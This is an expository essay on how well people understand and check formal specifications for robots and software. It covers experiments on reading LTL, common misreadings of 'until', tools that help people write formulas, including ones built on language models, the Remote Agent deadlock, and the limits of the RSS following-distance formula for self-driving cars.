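Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent and had no clear effect on their answers.

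The fair comparison for the 65 per cent score in the second experiment is the 62 per cent scored by that experiment's control group, which drew nothing. The rise from 45 per cent in the first experiment is not evidence of improvement, because the second offered two possible answers instead of three, which raises the expected score from guessing by 17 points. The game and formulas also differed, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who had given up, for example by spending less than a minute per question.

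That comparison is not very precise. Four of the 55 participants thought aloud and were not part of the main analysis. Without the eight who gave up, each group had about 14 members. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real benefit of ten percentage points. This experiment also lasted only one session, whereas much of the research showing strong benefits from active learning follows students for a semester or longer.

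The second experiment also found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid. The bias towards "valid" may therefore depend on the first experiment's game or its choice of answers, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect it.

### One route and all routes

A reader can judge a single route by comparing it, step by step, with each condition in the formula, but judging a specification means considering every route it permits, including routes that a well-designed robot would not take. One bad route is enough to show that the specification is invalid, but the reader cannot conclude that it is valid from any number of good routes without an argument that covers the rest.

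Checking a whole model against an LTL formula is harder for computers too than checking one trace (a run written out as a sequence of states). The time to check a trace grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace times the length of the formula, while the time to check a whole model can grow exponentially.

In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, 34 per cent of the routes drawn without feedback broke the specification, so some participants had misread the formula. But many of the participants who wrongly accepted an invalid specification had drawn routes that did satisfy it. They understood the rules well enough to produce examples of good behaviour, but missed the bad behaviour that the rules also allowed. The task may partly explain this, since a losing route within the rules is probably harder to draw than a winning one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may even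 have fixed people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still fail by not reaching the goal in time. This is close to how a model checker searches for a counterexample. In the small grid, a reader who imagines a robot trying to get its wheels wet will soon ask what happens after step 3.

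### How people misread "until"

People can also misunderstand the formula itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied three skills: deciding whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Nobody in the audience noticed, although some of them knew the logic.

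They gave students and researchers questions about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. One formula was Red U Blue, or "red until blue", which holds if blue is on at some moment and red is on at every moment before that. In each of the example traces below, the last state repeats for ever.

| Trace | Does Red U Blue hold? |
|---|---|
| red, red, red, red, … | no |
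| red, red, red and blue, red and blue, … | yes |
| blue, none, none, none, … | yes |

The most common mistake in questions of this kind was to accept the first trace, thinking that blue need not ever come on. This mistake accounted for 29 wrong answers among 57 students in one round of the survey and nine among 11 students in another. Two of the 29 researchers also made it, though each researcher saw only four of the nine trace questions. A less common mistake was to reject the second trace, thinking that red should go off when blue comes on. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 presentation by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, shows these two readings of what happens to red side by side.

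Both mistakes are natural in English. "Stay here until I call you" does not guarantee a call, and it suggests that you can leave once the call comes. The formula Red U Blue requires blue to come on eventually, and it allows red to stay on afterwards. Many people who write "until" want the weak version, (Red U Blue) ∨ G Red, which also holds if red stays on forever.

The difference can lead an engineer to misjudge what a proof covers. Suppose an engineer wants to assume that people stay out of an aisle until the robot's warning light turns off, and writes this as clear U light-off. This assumption excludes every run in which the light never turns off, so a proof that relies on it does not cover a light that is stuck on. An engineer who reads U as the weak version would believe that the proof covers this case.

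Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey's trace questions and found that people were less reliable when the trace did not satisfy the formula. They saw a parallel with the affirmation bias in their own experiment, but misreading "until" could produce the same pattern. Anyone who thinks the formula allows blue never to come on will wrongly answer "yes" to the first trace, even without a general tendency to agree.

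### Reading is easier than writing

The students who took the survey in 2021 got 23 per cent of the English descriptions and 47 per cent of the formulas wrong. The researchers got 15 and 28 per cent wrong. Greenman and colleagues say writing may be the most important of the three skills, because nobody can use the logic without it.

The most common error in writing was to leave out G. An engineer who wants a robot to stop whenever a person is in its path might write

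person in path → X stopped

Without a G in front, this formula concerns only the first moment of the run. If nobody is in the path when the robot starts, the formula is true whatever the robot does later. The pass is vacuous, and a vacuity test would detect it.

Vacuity tests do not catch every mistake. Several people, including researchers, tried to write "the red light is on in exactly one state" as F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which means that red is on at some moment and off forever after. A light that flashes five times also satisfies this formula, because its last flash meets the condition. A vacuity test finds nothing wrong, because every part of the formula affects the verdict. A correct version is F Red ∧ G (Red → X G ¬Red), which requires red to be on at some moment and off forever after the first such moment.

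Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the survey with new groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Three of the groups also answered questions about LTLf, a variant of linear temporal logic for runs that end. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging one trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a UK course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
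| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on LTLf | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| 31 US students, after reading a textbook | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| 24 students on the same US course, after a lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

In every group, judging one trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because the groups did not all answer the same questions. The symposium's experts appear to have done worse than the UK students, but many of the experts answered during a 15-minute slot, while the students did the survey as homework soon after lectures on the subject.

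The UK students misjudged only 2 or 3 per cent of single traces, which shows that people can learn what the operators mean. The volunteers in the capture-the-flag experiment had only a short introduction to the logic, so some of their errors may have come from not knowing it well enough. But a reader who never misjudges a trace still has to find the right trace to check.

### Earlier studies of Z

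Psychologists and computer scientists had found similar problems in the 1990s with Z, a notation that describes what each operation of a program does to the program's data. Z uses set theory and ordinary logic and has no temporal operators. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with a total of 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logic. They had used Z for an average of more than four years.

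One experiment tested how people reason from "if … then" rules. In one question, a reactor program follows the rule that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, then the status report is not "OK". Participants learn that the report is not "OK" and must say what follows about the temperature. The correct answer is nothing, because the rule allows other reasons for a bad report. In the hardest versions of this type of question, up to 45 per cent of participants drew a conclusion anyway. When the rule's condition was true and they only had to apply it, they were right 98 per cent of the time.

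Participants who saw realistic rules like this one answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for those who saw rules about colours and shapes. In the other experiments, however, participants who saw abstract rules did better on many tasks. Realistic content can help readers follow the logic, but it can also lead them to answer from what they know about reactors instead of from the rule.

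Expertise was the best predictor of a correct answer in this experiment, ahead of the type of inference and the realism of the material. This agrees with the modest benefit of familiarity in the capture-the-flag study. In his thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) asked whether people make the same systematic errors with formal notation as with everyday language. The experiments suggest that they often do. A formal notation gives "if" an exact meaning, but readers may still reason with its looser everyday meaning.

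In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) argue that the success of formal methods depends heavily on how easily people can understand the specifications. They tested students in a class on specification and verification. According to Siu and colleagues, the students were right 89 per cent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about operations that the specification left incomplete. They did best at recognising symbols and worst at noticing what the specification did not cover, which a person validating a robot also has to do. The study may therefore be less hopeful than readers who contrast it with Vinter's sometimes suggest.

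### How specialists work

A specialist might object that nobody in the field validates a specification just by reading it. An engineer runs a model checker, looks at a counterexample or a witness trace, changes the formula and tries again. Each step requires her to judge a single run, the task people do best in the surveys. Siu and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that experts in formal methods usually work with specifications at a higher level and may have little practice in checking them by hand. Greenman and colleagues also list the lack of tools and of a concrete application among their survey's limitations.

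The objection is a good reason not to use these error rates as estimates for professional practice. Human judgement is still needed, though, because a model checker only compares a model with a formula. If an engineer designs the robot and writes the formula with the same wrong idea in mind, the two will match and she will never see a counterexample. Greenman and colleagues make this point when discussing their study's limitation.

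The experiments were also unusual because a computer could have answered every question. "The blue team wins" is easy to express as a formula, so a model checker could have searched for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses. The experimenters needed a goal this clear to know which answers were right. Many goals outside the experiments have no ready-made formula, such as a hospital's wish that a robot not get in anyone's way.

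Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with a goal as simple as winning a game, they will probably do worse with realistic ones. This is plausible but not certain. Hurley and colleagues also say that people who know the task would be more useful participants than novices. A nurse, for example, knows her ward far better than a volunteer knows a game he learned half an hour ago, and she might immediately think of the trolley that blocks the corridor every morning. But a real robot would also have a longer specification and more ways to fail, which would make the specification harder for her to check. We can't tell from the capture-the-flag experiments which effect is larger.

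The payments also differed from real stakes. Participants earned money for each correct answer but lost nothing extra for approving a dangerous specification. An engineer who could lose her job over such a mistake might search longer for a bad case or simply reject more specifications.

None of these experiments compared formulas with alternatives, such as a neural network or an ordinary requirements document for the same robot. A short formula may well be easier to understand than a network with millions of parameters, and it is certainly easier to edit. But the results count against the stronger claim that people can reliably check a robot's behaviour by reading its specification. Siu and colleagues ask researchers to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, and to say who is supposed to understand them and for what purpose. This seems reasonable even if experienced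 engineers do better in later experiments, because those results would not apply to a nurse.

The question has become more practical now that large language models can translate English requirements into temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats evaluation by non-experts as a central challenge, because a formula with correct syntax may not mean what the requirement meant, and people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell. This study and the recent work on misconceptions look at translation and teaching, and do not repeat the capture-the-flag experiments. If a language model writes the formula, people avoid the task with the highest error rate in the surveys. They still have to decide whether to accept the formula, and volunteers in Hurley and colleagues' experiment got about a third of such decisions wrong.

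## Ways to help people write and check specifications

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, has written that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Hurley and colleagues quote her to explain why validation matters. They give no accident figures, so her claim is better treated as an expert's judgement than as a measured rate. If she is roughly right, a proof that software meets its requirements addresses the rarer cause of accidents.

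A requirement can be unsafe because nobody thought of some situation, or because an engineer turned a sensible English rule into a formula that means something else. Most of the aids researchers have built deal with mistranslation.

### One sentence, three formulas

Suppose a hospital gives an engineer this rule for its delivery robot: "Stop if a person is near until the path is clear." At least three formulas fit the sentence:

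- Strong until: G (near → (stopped U clear)). Whenever a person is near, the robot stays stopped until the path is clear, and the path does become clear.
- Weak until: G (near → ((stopped U clear) ∨ G stopped)). The robot may also stay stopped for ever if the path never clears.
- Expiring rule: (near → stopped) U clear. The robot stops for anyone nearby until the path is clear for the first time, and after that the rule no longer applies.

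The expiring rule looks perverse for a robot, but English allows it. "Wear a mask if you have a cough until the epidemic is over" has the same structure, and most people would read it as a rule that expires. The formulas give different verdicts on simple runs:

| What happens | Strong until | Weak until | Expiring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, a person stands in the robot's path and never leaves; the robot stays stopped | violated | satisfied | violated |
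| The path is clear at first, then a person steps into it and the robot drives on | violated | violated | satisfied |
| A person stands beside a path that is always clear, and the robot drives past | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

A model checker using the strong formula would report the motionless robot as a failure because of something the person did. The expiring formula would allow the robot to run into somebody.

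All three formulas allow the robot to drive past a person beside a clear path, because "stopped until clear" doesn't require the robot to stop if the path is already clear. If the hospital wants the robot to stop for anyone nearby, the engineer has to add G (near → stopped).

### Pattern catalogues

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by reusing formulas experts have already written. In 1998 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of common temporal properties with a formula for each. Each entry combines a pattern, such as "P always holds" or "S responds to P", with a scope, the part of the run where the pattern applies.

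For the hospital's rule, the pattern is "stopped always holds", and two scopes seem to fit. "After near until clear" gives the weak-until formula. "Between near and clear" covers only periods that end, so if the path never clears, it allows the robot to drive into the person. The engineer can see from the catalogue that there is a choice, but not which scope the hospital wants.

Claudio Menghi and colleagues later compiled a similar catalogue for mobile robot missions, with patterns for tasks such as patrolling and visiting places in order. Instructions about order can also be ambiguous. "Visit the pharmacy, then the ward" could mean F (pharmacy ∧ F ward), which allows the robot to visit the ward before the pharmacy too. Adding ¬ward U pharmacy rules out that earlier visit.

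Tests on language models give some evidence that patterns help. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) used small models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, to translate 70 English requirements into formulas. For each requirement, it showed the models the most similar worked examples, some of which came from the 1998 catalogue. When software already restricted the output to valid syntax, adding the examples raised the share of correct formulas from 50 to 76 per cent for the largest model and from 6 to 39 per cent for the weakest. The tests don't show whether an engineer would choose the right pattern.

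Fixed patterns also cover only part of what people want to say. NL2LTL, a tool that maps each sentence to a predefined pattern, got one of 36 difficult sentences right in a benchmark that Andresel and colleagues cite.

### Restricted English

NASA's requirements tool, FRET, has writers use a restricted form of English instead. Each sentence has fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and required response, and the software generates the formula from them. The hospital's rule would become something like "Whenever near, the robot shall, until clear, satisfy stopped". Since the condition and the timing have separate slots, the sentence cannot be read as an expiring rule. "Until" also has one defined meaning, though writers have to know it.

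*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project that used FRET to write 20 requirements for a robot arm that catches space debris, such as choosing a good point to grasp, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not suit the physical hardware. The project shows that restricted English can express the requirements of a real robot. To find out whether people make fewer mistakes with it than with temporal logic, researchers would have to compare similar groups of writers using each.

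### Practice on known mistakes

People can also learn to write better formulas. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor based on the mistakes found in the earlier surveys. The tutor generates a random formula and translates it into English, and the learner picks the matching formula from a list. Each wrong option contains a known mistake.

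One of the tutor's questions describes a machine whose headlight must be on, either at that moment or later, whenever its engine is on. The right answer is G (engine → F headlight). One wrong option lacks the G. Another lacks the F, so it requires the headlight to be on at the same moment as the engine. A learner who picks a wrong option sees a trace that shows how it differs from the right answer. The tutor records each learner's mistakes and chooses further questions based on them, giving more weight to recent ones. After five wrong answers, it explains the misconception that seems most likely.

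By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The largest group of wrong answers, 29 per cent, came from assuming a G that the formula did not contain. These figures show which mistakes are common, but not whether practice reduces them. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues relate a learner's chance of a correct answer to the number of questions they have already answered, allowing for differences between learners and formulas. Many users are students on a logic course, so this analysis cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the lectures. Picking a formula from a list is also easier than writing one.

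### Choosing between formulas by example

The surveys found that people judge single traces more reliably than they write formulas. Several tools therefore help users choose between formulas by asking them about traces. Given two candidate formulas, a program finds a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, then asks the user whether it is acceptable. For the strong and weak versions of the hospital's rule, the program might show the robot waiting forever behind a person who never moves. The hospital manager can answer without knowing any logic.

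In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe PICK, a tool they built on this principle. PICK obtains several candidates, typically about four from a language model, and shows the user examples on which they differ. It normally drops a candidate after two of the user's answers contradict it, and stops when it has one sufficiently supported candidate or none left. If none is left, either the language model has misunderstood the request or the user's answers are inconsistent.

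They tested PICK on regular expressions, which describe text patterns such as dates, with 50 people in each of three groups. The control group chose from a list of candidates without seeing examples. The other two groups classified examples, one with the list in view and one without it. The table gives the percentage of each group that reached the right result.

| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
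|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Valid calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Names of variables | 50 | 58 | 58 |

Classifying examples helped greatly on the word and date problems. On the time problem, only the group that classified examples without seeing the list of candidates did significantly better than the control group. The two groups that classified examples did not differ significantly on any problem, so there is no sign that reading the candidates gave them any further help. In the control group, 19 people chose an expression for the first problem that accepts only words of even length. Thirteen people in the control group said they used regular expressions regularly, and none of those 13 solved both the word and date problems.

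The result for dates may be too favourable. None of the candidates was correct, so the right outcome was to eliminate them all, which a person could also do by classifying examples carelessly. In pilot studies, when a single contrary answer eliminated a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate. The first problem had a correct candidate, so the large improvement on that problem is better evidence.

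For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues recruited people with essentially no knowledge of LTL and took the candidate formulas from respondents' answers in the earlier surveys. Participants made a median of 13 classifications for a problem with nine candidates, 10 for one with seven and 8 for one with three. Prasad and colleagues report that these novices did as well as people trained in LTL. This evidence is less direct than the result for regular expressions, because the trained people had taken part in earlier studies and had written their formulas themselves.

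### Searching every short formula

PICK can only find the right formula if it is among the candidates. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid this problem by generating every formula up to a certain size, except some redundant forms, in the variant of LTL for finite runs. Their program discards formulas that disagree with the user's answers. It picks two of the remaining formulas, finds a trace that satisfies only one, and asks the user about it. It has found the answer when no trace it can find distinguishes its current best guess from any other remaining formula.

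In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between:

G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver))

At one point the program's best guess requires only that a delivery follow each pickup at some later time. The program asks the user to classify a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user rejects it, which rules out the guess. The program can also ask questions in English, such as whether something is missing from a rejected run. In this example, the answer that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the number of runs the user had to classify from 20 to 16.

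Roy and Huang tried the method on 36 formulas and found every one when the program compared all the remaining candidates (up to 5.1 million). After ten initial traces, it needed fewer than seven more on average. However, a program that knew the right formula judged the traces in place of a user and made no mistakes. One wrong answer from a person would permanently eliminate the right formula. If someone misjudged three traces in a hundred, independently of each other, the chance of judging 16 correctly would be about 61 per cent. PICK's rule of two contrary answers allows for such mistakes but requires more questions.

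Examples can also fail to reveal an error that all the candidates share. None of the three formulas for the hospital's rule makes the robot stop for a person beside a clear path, so no trace that separates them will show that case. PICK also shows examples that its last remaining candidate accepts or rejects, which might include this case by chance. A search through all short formulas could find the missing condition, but only if its list of facts includes whether a person is near. Neither method can generate questions about things missing from the model, such as a fire exit.

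### Translation by language models

An engineer can also ask a language model to write the formula. nl2spec, a tool from 2023, has the model split a sentence into fragments and translate each one, so the user can correct a fragment without rewriting the whole formula. The table gives the results that Andresel and colleagues report for the 36 difficult sentences in the nl2spec benchmark. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the meaning an expert intended.

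| Method | Language model | Correct out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| nl2spec, first attempt | Codex | 16 |
| nl2spec, with added examples | Codex | 21 |
| nl2spec, with a user's corrections | Codex | 31 |
| LTLGuard, with all its examples | Qwen2.5-14B | 27 |
| LTLGuard, without examples that resemble the test | Qwen2.5-14B | 18 |

A user's corrections nearly doubled nl2spec's score, but the user has to recognise when a fragment is wrong. LTLGuard got 27 of 36 test sentences right, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as one of its examples. It got 18 right without those examples, which is a fairer measure of how it handles unfamiliar sentences.

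These scores may understate what language models can do, because Codex is old and Qwen2.5-14B is far smaller than the leading models. But two other studies from 2026 also found problems, in different formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, and found that they did not write specifications reliably. Only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, so the models have had little to learn from.

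*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) used 557 samples in which a model received an English requirement and a program and had to write a formal contract for the program. Many of the contracts caused correct programs to be rejected, only partly because of invalid syntax. Models also had trouble distinguishing a contract that expressed the requirement from one that described what a faulty program did. If an engineer verifies the faulty program against the second kind of contract, the proof succeeds despite the fault.

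### Matching the reference formula

Most tests of translation compare the output with a reference formula, which records one person's reading of a sentence. One sentence in the nl2spec benchmark is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Under the reference formula, c must eventually hold whenever at least one of a and b is false, but the sentence could also mean whenever both are false. If a and b each mean that a sensor is working, and c means that the robot stops, a robot with one broken sensor must eventually stop under the reference reading but may keep driving under the other.

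LTLGuard gave the reference answer when its examples included a nearly identical sentence, and the other answer when they did not. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with that example, the translation changed too. Matching the reference therefore showed that the tool had followed its example, but could not show what a particular speaker meant.

More lenient marking doesn't solve this problem. When Andresel and colleagues accepted any plausible reading, the number of correct answers without similar examples rose from 18 to 23. This assesses the tool more fairly, but an engineer needs the reading the hospital intended, and a plausible alternative may be dangerous.

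LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas contradicts itself, which can expose mistakes. In one test, the model turned "no request shall be granted" into a formula meaning that nobody ever makes a request, which conflicted with another rule that somebody does. But each formula for the hospital's rule is consistent on its own, so the check would accept any of them.

### Translating back into English

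The engineer could translate the formula back into English and ask the hospital whether it is right. This would catch a gross error, such as a rule about the wrong machine, but it is unreliable for subtler errors because the ambiguous word "until" tends to reappear in the translation. The strong formula becomes "whenever a person is near, the robot is stopped until the path is clear", and a careless translation of the weak formula gives the same sentence. The manager would recognise her own rule in that sentence and approve either formula.

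Greenman and colleagues had the same problem in their surveys. A student can translate Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" without understanding the U operator, so they added questions about traces. A language model that translates in both directions may also make the same mistake twice.

Literal translations, by contrast, can be hard to understand. The LTL tutor turns F (n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its developers admit is confusing. Even if a careful writer spelled out that the path must eventually become clear, the reader would still have to work out which runs this excludes. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were no more accurate with English text than with formulas.

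### Proposals for helping readers

After that experiment, Siu and colleagues suggested but did not test several ways to help people check specifications. One was to show people several specifications and ask which is valid, because people who see only one tend to approve it. The control group in the PICK study did something similar with regular expressions, and on each of the four problems at most 62 per cent of them succeeded. The study had no group that judged a single expression, so choosing from a list might still work better than judging one alone.

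Siu and colleagues also proposed showing example runs alongside a specification. The PICK study supports this for regular expressions, though it used examples chosen to distinguish between candidate expressions. Examples that only illustrate a rule might help less, since a reader who sees the robot wait for a visitor learns nothing about runs in which it does not wait. Another proposal was to rewrite specifications in equivalent forms that are easier for people to understand. This would need a separate experiment, because a shorter formula is not always easier to understand.

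Their last suggestion is to train people to find ways around rules, as auditors, quality inspectors and some lawyers learn to do. Courses in formal methods mostly teach people to construct rules. Someone trained to look for loopholes would ask how a robot could obey the hospital's rule and still hurt somebody. She might soon think of the visitor standing beside a clear path, whom the robot may pass without stopping under all three formulas.

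## How a proved system can fail in the world

A hospital could close every loophole in its rule and prove that the robot obeys it, and the robot might still hit a visitor, because the proof is about a model of the robot and the ward, and the model may be wrong. Researchers have examined this problem closely in the software of a NASA spacecraft and in a formula for a self-driving car's following distance.

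### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent take control of the space probe Deep Space 1. Its planner turned the mission's goals into sequences of tasks, its Executive carried them out by sending commands to the spacecraft, and a third component diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed the Executive two years before the flight and again a few days after it failed in space.

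The Executive runs many tasks at once, and they can conflict. One task may need a camera on while another tries to turn it off. A task must therefore claim a condition, such as "camera on", in a lock table before bringing it about. If a fault later turns the camera off, the Executive must interrupt the tasks that need it on. A small program called the daemon watches for such faults. It sleeps until something changes, compares the lock table with a database of what is true on board, starts a recovery if the two differ, and goes back to sleep.

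In the spring of 1997 Havelund and colleagues translated the core of the Executive by hand from about 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line model for the checker SPIN. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. Building it took about 12 person-weeks. Checking took one more week, and no single run needed more than about 20 seconds. They tried to verify that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that whenever a condition breaks, the Executive eventually stops every task that relies on it:

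G (condition broken → F tasks informed)

Neither property held, and the attempt exposed five programming errors. Four arose because tasks could interrupt each other at unexpected moments, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers said testing would probably not have found these errors.

One of the errors was in the daemon. A counter goes up whenever an event occurs, and the daemon reads it before going to sleep, to make sure that nothing has happened while it was busy. This can go wrong in three steps:

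1. The daemon reads the counter and finds no new events.
2. Before it falls asleep, a condition breaks and the counter goes up.
3. The daemon goes to sleep anyway, because it has already made its check.

The daemon has now missed the event and does not detect the broken condition. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

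### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took over the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. It worked well for most of a day and, as SpaceDaily reported, resolved a simulated instrument failure. At seven the next morning the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The Executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. That afternoon the team ended the experiment with a command from the ground.

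The cause was the same kind of error in a different part of the Executive. A task checked an event counter, found nothing new, and missed an event that arrived just before it began to wait. The other task would not send another event until the first responded, so each waited for the other indefinitely, which is called a deadlock. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground. Muscettola, who worked on the experiment, said in an article by McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

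The 1997 analysis could not have found this error, because the programmers wrote the faulty code later. It was also a trial of model checking, and the group had neither the task nor the staff to verify all of Remote Agent. Nobody had proved the program free of deadlocks, so the failure in flight did not contradict any proof. But someone who heard in 1999 that NASA had model-checked the Executive could easily have assumed that the check covered the whole program in its final form.

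On the Friday after the failure, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the source code and challenged them to find the error. The group knew only that the error involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some of them read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed these to the others without saying what they suspected. The others built a small model, and on Sunday morning the checker reported the deadlock.

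This is good evidence that model checking can find errors that testing misses. A tester cannot control when the scheduler switches between tasks, while a checker tries every order the model allows. The weekend experiment is weaker evidence that the checker would have caught the deadlock before the flight. By then the group knew there was an error, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997 while reading the code, so the checker confirmed what they already suspected.

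The group had also simplified the program by hand. In the weekend's model, for instance, the event counter returned to zero after two. This kept the number of states small, but nobody had proved that it preserved the program's errors. Such shortcuts do little harm when the checker finds an error, because a programmer can compare the counterexample with the real code. All the errors found in the 1997 model were also in the LISP program. The shortcuts would have mattered much more if the checker had found nothing, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their first model may have left some errors out.

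The team operating the experiment had already located the fault by late Tuesday afternoon, using data from the spacecraft. They wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had received little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur. On Friday Remote Agent ran again with the fault still in place and completed its remaining objectives in six hours.

### A formula for following distance

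Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the set of rules for self-driving cars that *Slow Down, Move Over* verifies. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that test drives alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

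"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), states that no car can rule out all accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, as judged by a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

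Suppose the rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at speed v_f. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The safe distance has three parts:

- While reacting, the rear car travels v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches the speed v_r + aρ.
- While braking from that speed, it travels at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r).
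- The front car travels at least v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The minimum distance between the cars is therefore

d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. A car that follows the rule must begin its response as soon as the distance falls below d. At that moment it still has room to react and stop, so it either regains a safe distance or comes to a halt without a collision. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes too short, and so on for the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* has one theorem for cars driving in the same direction and another for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

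Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car reacts within one second and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² in that time, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The table gives the safe distance for two braking rates for the rear car.

| Rear car's minimum braking | Travelled while reacting | Travelled while braking | Front car's stopping distance | Safe distance |
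|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 136.1 m | 56.3 m | 111.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 31.5 m | 181.5 m | 56.3 m | 156.8 m |

If the engineers assume braking of 4 m/s², the car will follow at 111.4 metres. If worn brakes or a wet road then reduce its braking to 3 m/s², the theorem is still true, but it no longer covers this car. In the worst case, the car hits the stopped front car at 16.5 metres per second, nearly 60 kilometres per hour. If the front car slows down gently, the cars don't collide, and nobody learns that the assumed braking figure was wrong.

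### What the formula leaves out

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) confirmed the RSS formula for common situations but found collisions that it does not account for. The paper was part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. Intel, where Weast worked, funded the research, and an Intel and Mobileye test fleet was already using RSS, so the criticism came from people who wanted the method to succeed.

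The formula can miss collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry in front at only 4 m/s², with the other figures as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car needs less room to stop than the lorry does. But during the car's one-second reaction time the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres, and it shrinks by another 6.1 before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed. A car that follows at less than 9.6 metres therefore hits the lorry while both are still moving. The original proof assumes that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but the statement of the result omits this condition. A careful reader could have found the error from the proof alone. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the missing case.

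Their other objections concern physical conditions. A car's braking rate varies with the friction between its tyres and the road, and with how hard the car presses on the road. On a downhill slope, the car presses less hard and gravity pulls it forward. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, leaving less for braking. Brakes lose power when they overheat or get wet. The front car may brake harder than expected because it has better tyres than its maker fitted, or a driver with unusually strong legs. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

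Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second. When both cars can brake well, the rear car at 0.6 g or more and the front car at 1 g or less, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. (One g is about 9.8 m/s².) When the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the safe distance is 727 metres. A single distance that was safe in all conditions would have to be at least that long, and other drivers would hardly tolerate such a gap in good weather.

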